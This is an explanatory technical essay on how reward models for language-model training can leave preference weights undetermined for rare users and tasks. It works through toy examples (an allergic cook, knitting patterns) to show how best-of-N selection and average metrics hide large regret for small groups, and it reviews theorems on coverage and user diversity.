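# Rare users, rare tasks and the worst-case errors of reward models

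## How a reward model learns, and what it leaves undetermined

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating how good the response is. To train it, developers of language models have people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and adjust the network until preferred responses tend to score higher. They then use the scores in place of human judgement where asking a person each time would be too slow or expensive.

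Most of the judgements used to train a reward model come from typical users making common requests. Some properties of a response matter a great deal to a few people but hardly vary in this data, or don't matter to anyone who supplied it. Training can then give those properties very different weights and still fit the data equally well. The resulting errors affect a small group and barely change the average score.

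### From one comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the classic procedure into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers now combine this with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Learned preferences remain important for style, tone and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

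A label such as "response A is better than response B" contains no number, so training needs a rule that connects labels to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Training minimises the sum, over all labelled pairs, of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). A pair whose winner leads by 2 adds 0.13 to this sum, while a pair whose winner trails by 2 adds 2.13, so pairs that the network ranks the wrong way round produce the largest corrections.

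Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that adding any function of the prompt to the reward therefore leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that comparing scores is meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

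Developers use the finished reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the language model is left unchanged and writes N responses to a prompt, and the system shows the user the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on a benchmark of comparisons is a strong signal of how well a reward model will work for best-of-N sampling, but is necessary and not sufficient for reinforcement learning. Both methods search for high scores, and can therefore turn up responses quite unlike those in the pairs that people labelled.

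### Tastes as weights on shared features

A single score per response has no room for the fact that people want different things. One common extension splits the reward into a part that all users share and a part that belongs to each user. In the notation that Kang (2026) uses in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, the reward of user u is

r_u(x, y) = ⟨λ_u, φ(x, y)⟩.

Here x is the prompt and y is a response. The shared features, φ(x, y), are a list of numbers that describe the response in the context of the prompt. The user head, λ_u, lists the weight that user u gives to each feature. The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

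For example, suppose x is a request for a chickpea dinner, and φ has two entries, how detailed the cooking steps are and how carefully the response flags allergens. Response A has detailed steps and no warning, so φ = (2, 0). Response B has less detail but warns that tahini contains sesame, so φ = (1, 1). A cook without allergies has the head (1, 0), which makes A worth 2 and B worth 1. A cook with a sesame allergy has the head (1, 3), which makes A worth 2 and B worth 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the cook without allergies picks A about 73 percent of the time, and the allergic cook picks B about 88 percent of the time. An ordinary reward model with one score for everybody is the special case in which all users have the same head.

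Real reward models have thousands of features, and nobody labels them "detail" or "allergens". A latent direction is any direction in this feature space along which responses can differ. It may mix many features and need not match a named concept. The choice of axes is partly a convention. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that applying any invertible linear transformation to the features and undoing it in the user heads leaves every reward the same. Such freedom does harm only when it changes which response ranks first, so this change of axes is harmless, as is adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt.

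Rare tasks raise the same problem as rare users. The weight of a property can depend on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose best level differs between summarising a text and writing a story. Some directions may matter only within one small family of requests, and if that family is rare in the data, the data contain little evidence about those directions.

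### A perfect fit with a weight left open

Suppose that in the training data every recipe with more detailed steps also flags allergens more fully, and by the same amount. This is quite plausible, since both tend to come with a longer response. The difference in features between two responses then always has the form (t, t). For the allergic cook, whose true head is (1, 3), the difference in reward is 1·t + 3·t = 4t. The heads (4, 0), (2, 2) and (5, −1) also give 4t. All four heads therefore predict the same probability for every comparison in the data, and we cannot tell them apart however much of this data we collect.

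The heads give different results when a pair breaks the pattern. Response B has one unit less detail than A and one unit more warning, so its lead over A is the second weight minus the first: 2 for the true head, 0 for (2, 2) and −4 for (4, 0). A reward model that learned (4, 0) would make no errors on the training comparisons but would confidently score the recipe without a warning higher for the allergic cook.

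In this example the data determine the sum of the two weights, which is the weight on "more detail and more warning together", but not the weight on "more warning at the expense of detail". In general, let d be the difference in features between the two responses of a training pair. An error e in the user head changes no prediction on the training data if ⟨e, d⟩ = 0 for every pair. In the example, the weights (4, 0) and (1, 3) differ by e = (3, −3), and every training pair has a difference of the form d = (t, t), so ⟨e, d⟩ is always zero.

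This suggests measuring how much a set of comparisons reveals about a direction v by adding up ⟨v, d⟩² over all the pairs. The sum is one measure of directional coverage. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, study the linear Bradley–Terry model with known features and prove an exact condition for the choice probabilities to determine the weights. Without side constraints on the weights, the condition is that this sum is positive for every direction v. If the sum is zero for some direction, removing the weights' component along it doesn't change the probability of any choice that the questionnaire covered. Collecting ten times as many comparisons of the same kind would multiply the sum by ten, so a sum of zero would stay zero.

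In practice the sum is often positive but small. Two properties that nearly always occur together can be separated in principle, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that strong correlations make estimation inefficient, so reliable results need large amounts of data. Identification can therefore be of little practical use for a rare group, which supplies little data.

Training still returns a number for a weight that the choices leave undetermined. Developers usually add a regulariser, a penalty that discourages large weights. In the recipe example, a penalty on the sum of squares would select (2, 2), which rates A and B as equal. That tie comes from the penalty, not from the cook's preferences. Li and Xu describe a similar effect in finite samples, even where the identification condition holds. The observed choices may by chance line up perfectly along some direction, and the likelihood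 then keeps rising as the weight in that direction grows without limit. A regulariser keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate's size then depends mainly on the strength of the penalty. A definite, stable-looking weight is therefore weak evidence that anyone's choices determined it.

A larger network or a statistical prior does not automatically resolve the ambiguity either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes this argument about a different ambiguity, between what labellers value, what they pay attention to and what they choose by default. Comparison probabilities alone cannot separate these, because explanations that fit equally well have the same likelihood. Separating them requires a further assumption or a new kind of observation.

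### Missing pairs and missing people

A direction can go unidentified because the compared responses never differ along it, as with the locked recipe features. A simpler example is a data set in which no recipe mentions allergens. Even if allergic cooks supplied thousands of labels, those labels would contain no information about how much they value allergen warnings. Deliberately adding a few recipes with warnings to the comparisons would help, but adding more labellers would not.

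Even when the responses vary enough, the data can lack users who care about the variation. Suppose many pairs differ in whether they include a sesame warning, but everyone who judges them has no allergy. The data do determine these users' weight on the warning, which is zero. But they give no information about the head of an allergic cook along this direction. The problem is worse if training also shapes the features φ, as it does in the models that Kang studies. Suppose the learned features misrepresent a response by an error g. The error distorts user u's reward by ⟨λ_u, g⟩, which is zero for every user whose head has no component along g. If that covers everyone in the data, the loss does not penalize the error. Labels that the cook provides later may not help, because there is no usable feature for her weight to act on.

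Pooling data across users can fill some of these gaps. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem, recovering many agents' rewards from their behaviour. No agent has to visit every situation if others do. At a minimum, though, the agents who visit each situation must together span the latent directions. Counting visits is not enough to check this, because two labellers with different tastes can cover two directions, one more than a thousand labellers with the same tastes. The paper's later theorems turn this idea into formal conditions.

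A latent direction is decision-relevant if an error along it can change which response ranks first. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden et al., 2026) gives a similar example with three roads that take 10, 12 and 30 minutes. A forecast for the slowest road can be off by several minutes without changing the driver's choice, but a small error on either of the others can make the driver take the 12-minute road instead of the 10-minute one. Kang's account of what user diversity must achieve concerns only decision-relevant directions.

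### Disagreement and noise

Minorities also lose out when groups want opposite things and the system gives everyone one score. If some users like a chatty tone and others dislike it, their heads have opposite signs along that direction, and a single score cannot satisfy both, even if the data cover the direction perfectly. With two groups of equal size and equally strong feelings, the pooled choices split evenly and the fitted reward difference is zero, which matches neither group's preference. More comparisons only make this average more precise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that a language model tuned to such averages may serve particular subgroups badly. Separate user heads can represent the conflict if the weights can be negative, as the method of Eldagla and colleagues allows.

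Labels can also be noisy, since the same person may answer the same question differently on two days. Li and Xu name two possible reasons, preferences that really are random and errors in the process of asking. The Bradley–Terry model allows for some inconsistency by predicting probabilities. Collecting more labels averages out independent errors, but not systematic ones such as a habit of choosing the longer response without reading it. Even independent errors average out slowly for a group that supplies few labels.

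Disagreement and noise can look the same in pooled data, since a fifty-fifty split may come from two opposed groups or from one indifferent group. Asking the same people repeatedly can separate the two. Missing coverage can't be detected this way, because the data lacks either the comparison that would expose it or the people who would care about it.

When users write their own prompts, disagreement between users and missing data can occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics and also prefer answers full of jargon. If only experts ask such questions, the data contain no comparisons showing that lay readers disagree with them about the answers. A model that pools the labels may then attribute the preference for jargon to the topic rather than to the experts.

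### Regret and its tail

Errors in the score affect a user only through the response she receives. Regret measures the resulting loss as the true reward of the best available response minus the true reward of the response the system chose. If the system shows the allergic cook recipe A, worth 2 to her, when recipe B was available and worth 4, the regret is 2. A reward model's scores for both recipes can be far off without causing any regret, as long as B scores higher than A. In best-of-N sampling, the available responses are naturally the N samples, so regret defined this way does not count the harm done when all N are poor.

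Average regret over all users can be low even when one group fares very badly. Tail regret is the average over only the worst-served fraction, though the term has no single standard definition. Mandi and colleagues average over the optimisation problems with the highest regret, for example the worst 10 percent. In finance, an average over the worst outcomes is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies this kind of average to the random outcomes of a learning process, so the tail consists of unlucky runs rather than a particular group of people.

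In what follows, tail regret at fraction α is the average regret over the worst-served share α of users, or of tasks where the text says so. One first averages regret within each user, which gives a number g_u, and then averages g_u over the users with the highest values until they make up the share α. In symbols,

tail regret at α = the minimum over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(0, g_u − η)] },

where E is the average over users and the best η is the cut-off between the worst-served share and everyone else. At α = 1 this is ordinary average regret.

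The definition involves choices that can change the verdict. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) describe two of these choices, though they measure prediction error rather than regret. The first is which attributes define the groups. Coarse attributes can hide a group that exists only at an intersection, such as one age band within one ethnic group. If the attributes are so fine that every case is its own group, the tail becomes a collection of individual errors. The second choice is what fraction of cases counts as the tail. They suggest basing it on the smallest group the evaluator wants to protect, or instead reporting the smallest fraction at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable.

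The tail of regret also differs from the tail of outcomes. Mandi and colleagues compare a road that always takes 30 minutes with one that takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 minutes on the tenth. The steady road is better on the worst tenth of travel times, at 30 minutes against 40, but worse on the worst tenth of regrets. A driver who takes it loses 25 minutes on the day the other road takes 5, while a driver on the other road never loses more than 10. For a reward model, a user whose request has no good answer is in the tail of outcomes but may have no regret. The tail of regret consists of users for whom a better response was available and the system didn't choose it.

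The fraction used to compute tail regret has to suit the size of the affected group. If 1 percent of users suffer all the regret, tail regret at 10 percent is a tenth of those users' average regret, and the plain average over all users is a hundredth.

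## How a small group can carry most of the error

In an invented example, a reward model has two latent directions. Direction 1 is how clearly a response is written. Direction 2 is how nearly the stitch counts in a knitting pattern add up, which matters only in answers to people who ask for knitting patterns. The true weight on each direction is 1. Developers train the model on 10,000 comparisons. In 9,990 of them, the two responses differ only along direction 1, by one unit. In the other 10, they differ only along direction 2, also by one unit.

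### How precisely the data fix each weight

The Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood of the data falls as a weight moves away from its true value. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives it for the linear Bradley–Terry model. Each comparison with feature difference d and choice probability P contributes d dᵀ · P(1 − P), and the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the fitted weights in large samples. No pair in the example differs along both directions, so each weight can be estimated separately. The information about a weight is the number of pairs that differ along its direction, times the squared difference, times P(1 − P).

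A lead of one unit with a weight of 1 gives P = σ(1) ≈ 0.731, so P(1 − P) ≈ 0.197. The standard errors are then

direction 1: 1/√(9,990 × 0.197) ≈ 0.023

direction 2: 1/√(10 × 0.197) ≈ 0.71.

The second is about 32 times the first, because the ratio of the two counts is 999 and its square root is about 32. The weight on clarity will almost certainly come out between 0.95 and 1.05, while the weight on stitch counts could easily come out at 0.3 or 1.7.

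The large-sample formula is rough with only ten pairs, but the exact probabilities are easy to calculate. The best-fitting weight is the logarithm of the ratio of labels favouring the better pattern to labels favouring the worse one, so a seven-to-three split gives 0.85. In about 3 percent of ten-pair data sets, most labels favour the worse pattern and the fitted weight is negative. In another 7 percent, the labels split evenly and the weight is zero. Roughly one developer in ten would therefore end up with a model that ignores stitch counts or prefers wrong ones. In about 4 percent of data sets, all ten labels agree and no finite weight fits best, the case Li and Xu warn about.

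Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the error slowly. A standard error of 0.1 on direction 2 requires about 509 knitting comparisons. If one comparison in a thousand is about knitting, the developers need about 509,000 comparisons in total.

Unlike the simple sum of squared differences, this measure multiplies each squared difference by P(1 − P). That factor is largest, at 0.25, when both answers are equally likely to be chosen, and close to zero when the choice is obvious. Shen and colleagues compare an obvious pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. If the ten knitting pairs each compared a good pattern with near-gibberish six units worse, each pair would carry less than half the information of a pair one unit apart. The labels would determine the sign of the weight but leave its size very uncertain.

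Coverage also depends on differences within pairs, and a varied collection of responses can contain very few of those. Suppose the answers to requests for simple scarves all have correct stitch counts, and the answers to requests for lace shawls are all off by the same amount. Direction 2 varies a lot across this data, but every comparison is between two answers to the same request, so direction 2 cancels in every pair. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study the trade-off when numerical ratings are available. Fitting the ratings directly can use variation between prompts, but it is biased if each prompt shifts all its ratings by an amount the model can't represent. Fitting differences between ratings removes that bias, but its accuracy depends on the geometry of the feature differences. They find that neither method is always better.

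Without the ten knitting comparisons, the loss no longer contains w₂, the weight on direction 2. If the developers add a penalty c(w₁² + w₂²), the only term that involves w₂ is c·w₂², which is smallest at w₂ = 0. The fitted model then gives the same score to all knitting patterns of equal clarity.

Putting the ten comparisons back only partly undoes this. With c = 5 and seven of the ten labels favouring the better pattern, the weight on direction 2 is 0.16 with the penalty and 0.85 without it. The penalty changes the weight on direction 1 by only half a percent, because 9,990 comparisons counteract it.

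Without a penalty, the outcome can be worse. Each gradient step changes the weights by a combination of the feature differences in the data, so the weight along a direction in which no pair differs never changes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses this fact in a proof about a simple linear network. If the starting weights are random and symmetric around zero, half of all training runs start and end with a negative weight on stitch counts.

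### What selection does to a wrong weight

Suppose a user asks for a knitting pattern and the language model writes 16, all equally clear, whose quality along direction 2 is normally distributed. Yu and colleagues show that when the reward is linear and the features are normal, the best of N candidates lies on average M_N standard deviations above the mean, where M_N is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws. For N = 16, M_N is about 1.77.

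With any positive weight on direction 2, the system picks the best of the 16 patterns. With a weight of zero, all 16 tie, so the system in effect picks one at random and the user loses 1.77 standard deviations on average compared with the best pattern. With a negative weight, the system picks the worst pattern, which by symmetry lies 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, so the average loss is about 3.53.

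These losses grow with the number of samples. With one sample there is no choice to make, so the regret is zero. With two samples the losses are 0.56 and 1.13, and with 64 they are 2.34 and 4.69. Generating more candidates only widens the gap between what the user could have had and what she gets, even though it is meant to help her.

These specific numbers assume a normal distribution, but the general pattern doesn't depend on it. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) measures quality by rank, the share of the model's possible responses that a given response beats. Without ties, the best of N samples has an average rank of N/(N + 1) whatever the distribution. For 16 samples that is 94 percent, compared with 50 percent for a randomly chosen sample and 6 percent for the worst of the 16.

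In practice, knitting patterns also differ in clarity. Suppose they vary independently along both directions, with a standard deviation of one in each. The average loss from selecting with learned weights is then (1 − ρ) · s · M_N, where s is the standard deviation of the true reward and ρ is the correlation between the learned score and the true reward. The learned weights (1, 0) give a loss of 0.73 and the weights (1, −1) give 2.50. The zero weight does less damage than before because the system still selects for clarity, which contributes to the true reward. The small positive weight of 0.16, which was harmless before, now gives a loss of about 0.47 because the system will often prefer a slightly clearer pattern to one with much better stitch counts.

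Yu and colleagues calculate the effect of the opposite mistake, where the learned score puts weight on a direction that the true reward ignores. If that direction adds as much variance to the score as the true reward does, selection loses 1 − 1/√2, or about 29 percent, of the possible gain. An undetermined weight can therefore also hurt people who don't care about the property, as long as their responses vary in it.

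Some flaws are rare events rather than matters of degree. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N can only return something the language model generated, so its chance of finding a rare flaw depends on how often the model produces that flaw and on the number of draws. If 1 percent of patterns contain a mistake that the reward model scores above everything else, a user sees the mistake 1 percent of the time with a single sample, 15 percent of the time with 16 samples, and 47 percent of the time with 64.

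The average over all users can rise while the rare group's outcome falls. Suppose the weight on direction 2 is negative and knitters make up 1 percent of users. Going from one sample to 16 lowers the knitters' average reward by 1.77 standard deviations and raises everyone else's by 1.77, if their responses vary just as much along direction 1. The average over all users rises by 1.73, and a developer who plots it against the number of samples sees it keep rising.

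Sometimes the overall average does fall. Yu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, write up to 512 answers to each problem, and used a reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent. The linear model with normal features can't produce a rise followed by a fall, because the expected reward is a fixed multiple of M_N. *Whether or Where?* (2026) similarly finds that when answers are either right or wrong and the errors in the score are normal, the chance of selecting a wrong answer shrinks slowly towards zero as N grows. The measured falls therefore suggest errors that are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. These results are averages over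 whole benchmarks, so they show how much damage selection with a poor score can do, but not which users it affects.

### When the rare group carries most of the regret

Let knitters be 1 percent of use, which is ten times their share of the training comparisons. Stipulate that the average regret per request is 2.0 for knitters and 0.01 for everyone else. A zero weight and 16 samples would produce the 2.0 if the standard deviation along direction 2 were about 1.13. The 0.01 stands for the small errors that any real reward model makes on common requests. Average regret over all requests is then

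0.01 × 2.0 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0200 + 0.0099 = 0.0299,

and the knitters' part of it is 0.0200/0.0299, or about 67 percent. One percent of use carries two thirds of the regret. Tail regret is 2.0 at 1 percent and 0.21 at 10 percent.

In general, a group with share p of use carries more than half of the total regret when

p · R_rare > (1 − p) · R_common,

where R_rare and R_common are the average regrets per request inside and outside the group. For a group of 1 percent this means that its regret per request has to be more than 99 times everyone else's. In the example it is 200 times. If the knitters' regret were 0.5 it would be only 50 times, and their share of the total would be 0.0050/0.0149, or about 34 percent.

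| Group's share of use | Regret per request in the group | Regret per request outside it | Group's share of total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 0.01 | 67% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 0.01 | 17% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 0.001 | 95% |

A smaller group contributes fewer requests, so it can carry most of the total error only if its regret per request is far higher than that of other groups. Rarity can contribute to this gap indirectly, because a group that supplies few training comparisons is more likely to have a badly wrong weight. But a rare group can still supply enough comparisons to make such an error unlikely. If knitting had the same 1 percent share in training as in use, there would be 100 knitting comparisons, the standard error would be 0.23, and a negative weight would be very unlikely.

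The last row of the table also shows that the group's share of total regret is a poor measure of how badly off its members are. When the developers cut everyone else's regret to a tenth, the knitters' share rises from 67 to 95 percent although nothing has changed for the knitters. As a system gets better at common requests, its remaining regret will tend to fall on the groups that did not benefit.

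All of this assumes that one user's regret can be added to another's. But under the Bradley–Terry model, reward differences reflect how consistently a person chooses, so a careless chooser has smaller differences than a careful one, even if a bad answer hurts both equally. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) go further and doubt that numerical rewards mean much beyond how they rank responses, because nobody observes them directly. They prefer the win rate, the probability that the chosen response beats a random response from the same language model.

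A small group is less able to carry most of the total loss when loss is measured by win rate, because no one can lose more than 1. With 16 samples, the best pattern has a win rate of 0.94 and a random one has 0.50, so a zero weight lowers the knitters' win rate by 0.44. They would carry most of the total loss only if everyone else lost less than about 0.0045 per request. Whether a small group dominates can therefore depend on the unit used to measure loss, though the group's own loss is large in either unit.

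### Why accuracy hardly moves

Suppose the reward model puts 90 percent of common pairs and 50 percent of knitting pairs in the right order, where "right" means the true order and not a noisy label. Overall accuracy is

0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 50% = 89.6%.

If the model handled knitting as well as everything else, its accuracy would be 90 percent. Knitting accounts for two thirds of the regret but lowers accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, which is less than half the standard error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs. Even if the model got every knitting pair wrong, its overall accuracy would be 89.1 percent.

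Accuracy counts a mistake on a knitting pair the same as any other mistake. The reward model misorders one in ten common pairs, yet the regret on common requests is only 0.01. This can happen when most of the misordered pairs are near-ties, because the user then sees a response almost as good as the better one. Mistakes on the knitting pairs cause high regret, and selection increases it further.

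A developer who chooses between versions by accuracy can therefore ship the worse one. Say a new version gets 91 percent of common pairs right but has a negative weight on direction 2, so it gets every knitting pair wrong. Overall accuracy rises from 89.6 to 90.1 percent. The knitters' regret doubles to 4.0, because picking the worst of 16 gives twice the regret of picking at random. Even if regret on common requests falls by a tenth, average regret rises from 0.030 to 0.049.

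Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards are unbounded, regret can be arbitrarily large even when pairwise error is arbitrarily small. Pairwise error is the probability that the reward model and the true reward rank two random responses differently, with a tie under only one of them counting as half a disagreement. In their construction, the reward model gives every response in one small region the same top score. Most of the region is excellent, but a sliver of it is worthless. Because the scores are tied, the selection method may often pick from the sliver. Disagreements occur only in pairs with exactly one response from the sliver, so shrinking it can make the pairwise error arbitrarily small. Multiplying the true reward by a large constant then multiplies the regret without changing the ordering of responses or the pairwise error.

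They also prove that the reverse can happen. If most responses lie very close together in true reward, a tiny random error in the scores scrambles their order. The scores' average squared error can go to zero while a fixed fraction of pairs stays in the wrong order. So a small error in the scores doesn't guarantee many correct orderings, just as the number of wrong orderings doesn't limit how much harm they do.

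### Why a held-out set repeats the blind spot

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they set aside before training. In the example, a held-out set of 10,000 pairs contains about ten knitting pairs, like the training set. If the weight on direction 2 is 0 instead of its true value of 1, the expected loss on a knitting pair rises from 0.582 to 0.693, but the average loss over the whole held-out set rises only from 0.5822 to 0.5823. A weight of −1 raises that average to 0.5827.

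Near the true weights, the average loss rises by approximately

½ · Σ_j q_j · P(1 − P) · e_j²,

where q_j is the share of pairs that differ along direction j and e_j is the error in that weight. The shares q_j are the same in the training set and the held-out set if developers draw both from the same source. That gives an error of 1 on stitch counts about the same effect on the held-out loss as an error of 0.03 on clarity. An error that training had little reason to correct is also one that the test barely registers. Tran and colleagues define coverage in their model through a similar ratio, the error weighted by how often the data visit each case divided by the unweighted error.

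If there are no knitting comparisons, q₂ is zero and the held-out loss is the same for every value of w₂, so good performance on the test is no evidence about that weight. Making the test larger doesn't make the problem easier to see in the average loss, because the shares stay the same. A set of a million pairs drawn in the original proportions would contain about 1,000 knitting pairs, enough to reveal the problem if someone looked at them separately.

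Developers use held-out loss not just for the final test but also to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty or when to stop training, so they will tend to pick settings that suit direction 1. The penalty that cut the weight on stitch counts to 0.16 adds less than 0.0001 to the average loss, so the usual tuning process would give them no reason to avoid it.

### What a low average guarantees

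Let ε be the average regret over all requests, and let R_g be the average regret within a group that has share p of use. Then

ε = p · R_g + (1 − p) · R_rest.

Regret is never negative, so R_rest ≥ 0 and R_g ≤ ε/p. This is the tightest bound possible without further assumptions, because R_rest can be zero. In the example ε is 0.0299, so from the average we can conclude only that the knitters' regret is at most 2.99, while its actual value is 2.0. For a group of 0.1 percent, the bound is 29.9.

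The same argument applies to accuracy. The overall error rate in the example is 10.4 percent, and dividing it by the group's share of 0.01 gives a bound of 1,040 percent, which rules out nothing. A model with that overall error rate could get every pair wrong for any group with less than 10.4 percent of the test pairs. Published guarantees often concern averages too. Kang defines regret as an average over prompts and users, and Lee and colleagues define it as an average over prompts, so a small bound on either average gives a rare group only the ε/p guarantee.

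Best-of-N selection weakens the guarantee further. Sriraman and Block bound the difference between the true win rate of the selected responses and the win rate the reward model predicts. If selection makes no response more than M times as likely as before, the difference is at most M times the pairwise error. Best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely, so M can be N. If the pairwise error averaged over all requests is ε, it can be as high as ε/p for a group that makes up a fraction p of requests, and the bound for that group is N·ε/p. With 16 samples and a group of 1 percent, this is 1,600ε. To guarantee that the group's true win rate is within 0.1 of the predicted one, the overall pairwise error would have to be below 1 in 16,000.

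## What the theorems establish about coverage of latent directions

A low average error protects a rare group only if we also know which latent directions the data cover. Theorists have studied coverage mostly for learners that pool data from many users or tasks to find shared features. Their theorems give conditions on how varied those users or tasks must be.

### Source tasks that span the features

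*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Nilesh Tripuraneni, Michael Jordan and Chi Jin, 2020) studies a learner that first uses many source tasks to learn a shared representation, then fits a small task-specific function on top of it for a new task. The learner needs little data from the new task if the source tasks are diverse enough to determine the representation.

The linear case shows what "diverse enough" means. Suppose source task t has weights w_t on the shared features, and the learned features are wrong by g. The prediction for task t is wrong by ⟨w_t, g⟩, and the average squared error over the source tasks is gᵀWg, where W is the average of w_t w_tᵀ. As with user heads, training does not penalise g if it is at right angles to all the source weights, but g can still make predictions for a new task wrong.

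Let ν be the smallest eigenvalue of W, which is the minimum of vᵀWv over vectors v of length 1. The squared length of g is at most the source error divided by ν, and the same limit applies to the squared error on any new task with weights of length 1. Suppose 99 source tasks use only the first of two features and one uses only the second, all with weight 1. Then ν is 0.01, and an average squared error of 0.001 on the source tasks allows a squared error of up to 0.1 on a new task that uses only the second feature. Adding 900 more tasks that use only the first feature lowers ν to 0.001, and the same average error then allows a squared error of up to 1 on that new task.

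### A diversity condition on user heads

Kang applies this idea to personalised reward models, with users in place of tasks and user heads in place of task weights. In each round, one of a fixed, finite set of users arrives with a prompt, the language model writes a few responses, and the user picks one. The learner refits the shared features and all the user heads to the choices so far, then makes high-scoring responses more likely. It is greedy, meaning that it never shows a response just to learn from the reaction. Regret compares each user's best response with the one the learned scores rank first.

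The counterpart of W is the second-moment matrix of the user heads, G = E[λ_u λ_uᵀ], which weights each user by how often she arrives. In the recipe example, suppose 99 percent of cooks have the head (1, 0) and the 1 percent with a sesame allergy have the head (1, 3). Then G has diagonal entries 1.00 and 0.09 and off-diagonal entries 0.03. If the learned features misstate the allergen warning by one unit, so that g = (0, 1), the average squared error in the scores is gᵀGg = 0.09, all of it from the allergic cooks.

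If G has full rank, every feature error changes the scores of at least some users. Kang proves that full rank is sufficient and describes it as the counterpart of the older task-diversity conditions. The main theorems use a weaker condition, decision-relevant user diversity. It compares the true reward function with alternatives that have nearly the same user heads but different features, excluding those whose regret is below a set threshold. The condition holds if gᵀGg, averaged over prompts and responses, stays above one fixed positive number for every remaining alternative whose heads are close enough to the true ones. It fails if this average approaches zero along even one sequence of these alternatives.

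When this condition holds, the greedy learner's total regret over infinitely many rounds is finite. When it fails, according to Kang, total regret over T rounds grows at least in proportion to log T for some possible truth. This applies to every learner that keeps the probability of each response within a fixed factor of its probability under the original language model. Log T grows slowly, doubling between a thousand rounds and a million, but it has no upper limit.

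A separate theorem covers comparisons that developers collect in advance from the original language model. For these comparisons, the probability of nonzero regret falls exponentially with their number, so reducing expected regret to ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε).

### Directions that never change the top response

Rivals without regret are exempt because users see responses, not scores. Kang proves that the wrong response can rank first only if some score is off by at least half the gap between the best response and the second best. Suppose three recipes are worth 5, 2 and 1 to a cook, and an unidentified direction can move each score by at most 1. The best recipe still scores at least 4, and neither of the others can score above 3. The other two may change places, but the cook gets the best recipe whatever weight the model learned, so collecting data to settle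 that weight would not help her.

Whether a direction is harmless in this sense depends on the responses available. A later language model might write three equally detailed recipes that differ only in their warnings, and the same direction would then determine which one she sees.

It also depends on showing only the top response. In reinforcement learning, developers often penalize the model for moving away from the original model, so the trained model still produces a range of responses. The probabilities of these responses depend on all the score differences, so an error in the scores of lower-ranked responses changes what users see. Kang notes that regret measured with such a penalty can keep growing logarithmically even where the regret of the top response stops growing.

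### Whether diversity can fail at all

Kang's theorems rest on two assumptions. The first, compactness, is that the possible features and heads form a closed and bounded set and that scores vary continuously with them. The second, a uniform gap, is that under every reward function in the class, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed amount for almost every user and prompt. The offline theorem uses both assumptions but no diversity condition, so it is worth checking what that condition adds online.

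The offline proof shows that every rival with regret of at least ε has a loss gap of at least some positive γ. A rival's loss gap is the amount by which its expected training loss exceeds that of the true reward function. A rival with a loss gap of zero predicts the same choices as the truth for every user in the population, so it ranks the same responses first and causes no regret. If rivals with regret of at least ε could have loss gaps arbitrarily close to zero, then by compactness some sequence of them would converge to a rival with a loss gap of exactly zero. By continuity, which the proof gets from the uniform gap, this limit would still have regret of at least ε, which contradicts the fact that a rival with no loss gap causes no regret.

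In an appendix theorem of the same preprint, Kang states that, under the two assumptions, such a γ exists if and only if decision-relevant user diversity holds. Since γ always exists, diversity always holds. The logarithmic lower bound then applies to a case that can't occur, and the bounded-regret theorem doesn't need its diversity condition. This is an inference drawn here from the preprint's lemmas, whereas Kang presents diversity as a condition that can fail and that separates two kinds of learning problem.

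The conclusion is less surprising when applied to a population of cooks without allergies. Their heads don't span the two features, and G has an eigenvalue of zero. But a rival that misstates only the allergen feature causes no regret to anyone in this population, so the definition exempts it. The population is therefore formally diverse, but the model may be badly wrong for an allergic cook who arrives later. Kang's simulations of online learning don't test this case, since they use only a population that meets the condition.

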